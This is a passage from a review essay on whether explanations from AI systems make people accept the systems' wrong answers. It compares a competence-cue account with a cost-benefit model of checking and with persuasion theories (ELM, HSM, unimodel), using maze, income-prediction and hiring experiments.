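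A simple formula captures the idea. Let R be the value of a right answer, p the chance of being right by copying the AI, and q the chance of being right after checking. Checking is worthwhile if

(q − p) × R > cost of checking.

Suppose copying the AI gives the right answer 80% of the time, checking raises this to 96%, and a right answer earns 50 cents. Checking then adds an average of 0.16 × 50 = 8 cents. Someone who would need at least 12 cents to make the effort of checking will copy. If an explanation makes checking easy enough that they would do it for 3 cents, checking becomes worthwhile, so overreliance should fall.

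The same explanation should make no difference on an easy task, where checking without it costs only 2 cents, because people will check anyway. It also shouldn't help if it is so tedious to follow that checking still costs 12 cents. Vasconcelos et al. suspect that many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking the explanations took about as much work as doing the task.

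One experiment tested the idea with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits was correct, and an AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an answer. For some participants, it also highlighted its route to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no difference to overreliance on mazes of 10 by 10 squares. On 25 by 25 mazes, overreliance tended to be lower with the route, but the difference was too uncertain to count as an effect. On 50 by 50 mazes, the route clearly reduced overreliance. The competence-cue account suggests the opposite, because people should depend most on a cue when they find it hardest to judge the answer themselves.

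Making errors easier to see helped even more. In an exploratory study, the highlighted route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. In another study, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per right answer. The larger bonus reduced overreliance, as the formula predicts for a higher R.

Vasconcelos et al. also measured how much people valued the explanations. Seventy-six participants repeatedly chose between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and solving one with the answer and an explanation for fewer credits. The smaller payment fell each time they accepted it and rose each time they refused, until it settled near the point where they found the two options equally attractive. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on easy ones,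 and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for the same route in words.

The written routes are the most direct evidence on the competence-cue account. They listed every step ("left, up, right" and so on) and were laborious to check against the maze. If the presence of an explanation suggested competence, people should have accepted more wrong answers with a written route than with no explanation, but they did not at any maze size. Vasconcelos et al. conclude that these explanations did not act as an additional signal for trust.

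The study's design is a reason to be cautious about this conclusion. The researchers left out features that tend to build trust, so that differences in trust would not obscure the effects of cost. Before the main task, participants also solved practice mazes with the AI and learned each time whether they were right. Since they already had evidence of how often the AI erred, they could learn little more about its competence from an explanation. People who meet an AI for the first time might respond differently.

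The highlighted routes also always revealed when an answer was wrong. Most explanations give much weaker evidence of whether an answer is right, so they probably do less to reduce the effort of checking.

The cost-benefit model and the competence-cue account could both be right, because the first predicts when people will check an explanation and the second describes what they do with one they have decided not to check. An unchecked explanation should have no effect under the cost-benefit model alone, but should raise acceptance under the competence-cue account. Easier checking also can't explain why Kim and colleagues' participants agreed with more wrong answers when they saw explanations, unless the explanations misled the people who checked them.

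### Overload, intuition and surprise

An explanation might also make people miss errors by giving them too much to look at. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested this in 2021, after experiments where people estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. People who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. If seeing its workings had made the model look more competent, they should also have followed its predictions more closely overall, but they did not.

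If people accept wrong advice because they are overloaded, removing irrelevant detail from the explanation should help them reject it. Under the competence-cue account, removing that detail should make little difference as long as some explanation remains.

The overload explanation depends on people trying to use the information they see. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at how people use such information by having 26 people think aloud as they used an AI. Some guessed whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and others guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Participants made every decision first alone, then again with the AI's predictions and explanations. Most had experience with machine learning.

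Half the explanations were feature-based and came from LIME. The other half showed the two most similar people in the AI's training data, along with the AI's predictions for them and the correct answers. Participants gave three kinds of reason for overriding the AI. Some had a strong feeling about the answer, like the participant who knew that truck drivers can earn a lot. Others disagreed with how much weight the AI gave a piece of information, or saw signs that the prediction was unreliable.

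In the cases where participants had been right alone and the AI was wrong, they kept their right answer 13 times out of 31 with feature-based explanations. With examples, they kept it 24 times out of 38. The 18 cases in which people gave up a right answer after seeing a feature-based explanation fall into three groups:

| What the participant said while thinking aloud | Cases |
|---|---|
| Had only a weak feeling about the answer, so deferred to the AI | 8 |
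| Agreed with the explanation | 6 |
| Disagreed with the explanation but followed the AI anyway | 4 |

So people seem to have found the reasons convincing in only a third of these cases. The last group comes closest to the competence-cue account, because they accepted the advice even though they thought the explanation was poor. But there is no evidence that the explanation made the AI seem more competent to them, and they may have followed its prediction for some other reason. The people who deferred because they were unsure might have done the same without an explanation. Chen and colleagues could not check this, because every prediction came with an explanation.

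The examples seem to have helped largely by revealing the AI's mistakes. Participants kept their right answer in 13 of 15 cases when the AI had been wrong about both of the similar people, and in 11 of 23 when it had been right about at least one of them. An explanation can therefore make an AI look less reliable, so the competence-cue account can apply only to explanations that don't reveal the AI's mistakes.

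In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues examined the related idea that people catch an AI's errors when its output violates their expectations. They asked 218 people to rate how well six applicants suited a job in insurance and finance. Participants read each applicant's CV and saw the AI's suitability score. The scores were accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how factors such as grades and English skills affected each score.

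People found the inaccurate scores more surprising, and their own ratings differed from these scores by about 12 points more than from the accurate ones. In a mediation analysis, surprise accounted for about 43% of this gap. It also accounted for all of the difference in how much they trusted the AI and how competent they thought it was. Anchoring on the AI's score may partly explain the rest of the gap in ratings.

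Hunsicker and colleagues expected the bar charts to make errors more surprising, because people could compare the charts with the CVs. The charts did not make people more or less surprised, and people who saw them stayed closer to the inaccurate scores. The researchers suggest that having an explanation may have mattered more than what it showed.

The charts did not make the AI seem more competent, which weakens this result as evidence for the competence-cue account. The correlation between seeing charts and perceived competence was −0.04. With 218 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.09, which leaves room for only a small increase. Trust did not rise either. The charts did make people feel they better understood how the AI worked (3.04 against 2.58 on a five-point scale).

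One possible explanation is that people used the content of the charts. The researchers had lowered the bars to match the inaccurate scores, so a chart could mislead someone who relied on it. Hunsicker and colleagues raise another possibility, that people took the charts as a sign of openness, much as Liao and Sundar suggested. In that case the presence of an explanation would still be a cue, but to openness rather than competence.

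### Could any result contradict the two theories?

The ELM and the HSM can accommodate most of these findings. Under the HSM, belief in an AI's competence can make people read an ambiguous explanation charitably, while a plain contradiction overrides that belief. Kim and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with the HSM, but they count against the simplest version of the competence-cue account, in which nobody takes in the explanation's content.

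The ELM is even more accommodating, because it lets an explanation play several roles. Some of the experiments on AI advice show how easily one can choose a role after the fact:

- People responded most slowly to the most extreme narratives, so perhaps those narratives prompted them to think.
- Bogus explanations about Eurovision songs did not raise acceptance, so perhaps people judged them as arguments.
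- People who like thinking copied an AI's mistake about carbohydrates more often than people who don't, so perhaps its reasons satisfied them and they stopped thinking.
- In the used-car experiment, holding the AI responsible predicted accepting wrong advice, so perhaps those participants felt less motivated to check.

Each of these explanations might be correct, but none of the experiments tested it.

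The ELM can be tested even though it allows the same variable to play several roles. It predicts that a variable will mainly act as a cue when people are unlikely to think about the message, and as an argument or a source of bias when they are likely to. When it is unclear whether the message deserves attention, the variable should affect how much people think. Researchers can test these predictions if they establish how much people are thinking separately from whether they accept the advice. If they instead infer that people were thinking because the content made a difference, no result could contradict the theory.

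Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment knew little about the questions and could hardly check the facts, but they were well able to check whether an explanation was consistent. A reader needs no knowledge of South America to see that 213 million is not two-thirds of 430 million. If we consider only participants' knowledge of the topic, the ELM might seem to predict that content would matter little. Predictions about elaboration therefore have to specify what people are able to judge, and most experiments on AI advice don't do this in advance.

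### One route to persuasion or two?

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, questioned the distinction between cues and arguments on which both theories rest. In their unimodel, both are evidence, and people draw conclusions from them in the same way. They illustrate this with an environmental expert who says that freon should be banned because it destroys the ozone layer.

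One listener might reason from the argument:

1. Anything that thins the ozone layer should be prohibited.
2. Freon thins the ozone layer.
3. So freon should be prohibited.

Another might reason from what the ELM would call a cue:

1. If an expert offers an opinion, it is valid.
2. Dr. Smith is an expert.
3. So Dr. Smith's opinion about freon is valid.

Both listeners apply a general belief they already hold to a particular fact, and without that belief the fact would not persuade them. Kruglanski and Thompson compare cues and arguments to caplets and tablets of the same painkiller. A given tablet may be stronger than a given caplet, but the drug works the same way in both.

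On this view, the effect of evidence depends on how relevant it seems, how noticeable it is and how hard it is to process. People who are distracted or don't care will use only simple evidence. In the 1981 examination experiment, the students heard eight arguments, while the information about the source was brief. Students with little at stake may have relied on the source information simply because it was easier to use.

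If so, the pattern should reverse when the source information is harder to process than the argument. A long, complicated account of a speaker's credentials should mainly influence motivated listeners, while a single short, obvious argument should influence unmotivated ones too. Kruglanski and Thompson report four experiments that support their model.

The unimodel fits the maze studies well. A blue line on the far side of a wall is an argument in the ELM's sense, because it bears directly on whether the answer is right. But it takes almost no effort to understand, and nobody who saw it accepted a wrong answer. The written routes contained much the same evidence in a form that was hard to use, and they did not help.

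The competence-cue account is also easy to restate in the unimodel's terms. The general belief would be that systems able to explain their answers are usually right, and the fact would be that this system has explained its answer. Hurried people would rely on this reasoning because noticing an explanation is easier than evaluating one. The account therefore works without two separate kinds of persuasion, as long as people hold the belief and find the presence of an explanation the easiest evidence to use.

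Kruglanski and Thompson's article drew 15 commentaries, including some from Petty, Chaiken and their colleagues. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) answered them in *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message*.

Defenders of the ELM can argue that the unimodel's critique targets a distinction that is not part of the theory. Under the ELM, a source's characteristics can serve as arguments as well as cues. For example, viewers of an advertisement for a beauty product may take an attractive person's looks as evidence that the product works. Peripheral persuasion also need not be easy, since people can reason at length without considering the merits of the issue. And when someone comes to like a brand because it appears alongside something pleasant, it is not obvious that they have reasoned from evidence at all.

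*Dual routes or a one-way to persuasion*, a later comparison of the two models, concludes that the unimodel explains nothing about persuasion that the ELM cannot. It also finds the distinction between two kinds of process useful for understanding when and how attitudes change.

The first of these conclusions is less impressive than it sounds, because a theory flexible enough to fit nearly any result will also fit its rivals' results. The unimodel has a similar weakness, because whenever a piece of information persuades someone, a supporter can propose a general belief that would have made it relevant. That explanation is only a guess unless researchers measured the belief beforehand.

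The unimodel and the ELM differ on how a hurried reader should respond to one short, clear reason. Under the unimodel, the quality of the reason should matter to this reader because judging it takes little effort. Under the ELM, quality should matter less when people have little motivation to think, even if the argument is short. An experiment on AI advice could test this by giving rushed or indifferent people a good or a bad reason of about ten words.

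### Results that would count against the account

Some results would be hard to reconcile with the competence-cue account under any of these theories. The clearest example would come from a study that gave hurried readers wrong advice with a real explanation, an empty explanation or no explanation, and that was large enough to detect a rise in acceptance of a few percentage points. If the real explanation raised acceptance and the empty one did not, people would have to be responding to something in the content. Defenders of the account could not explain this by careful or biased reading, because the account is supposed to apply best to people who barely read.

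Defenders of the competence-cue account could object that the empty explanation looked too strange to count as a reason. Researchers should also test explanations that seem normal at a glance but have no bearing on the answer, like the logically invalid ones in Danry and colleagues' experiment. If those also failed to persuade hurried readers, the objection would be much weaker.

The account would also be undermined if explanations had the same effect on people who no longer believed that explaining an answer is a sign of competence. Researchers could show participants several examples of an AI defending right and wrong answers equally fluently, then check that they had dropped this belief. If explanations still raised acceptance as much as before, the belief could not be the cause.

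Third, Hunsicker and colleagues' participants stayed closer to inaccurate scores when they saw explanations, but did not think the AI was more competent. If other studies found the same with explanations that contained no misleading content, the account would be wrong about why the presence of an explanation matters. Defenders might say that people infer competence too quickly to report it. They would then need another way to detect this inference, such as asking participants to bet on the AI's next answer before they see it.

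Researchers could test the account further with contradictory explanations like those Kim and colleagues studied. They would give each wrong answer in one set of questions a consistent explanation, a contradictory one or none, and put half of the participants under time pressure. The account predicts that hurried people will accept wrong answers more often with a contradictory explanation than with none, because they will notice that there is a reason but miss the contradiction. If they don't, and a check confirms that the time limit made them worse at spotting contradictions, the account fails under the conditions most favorable to it.
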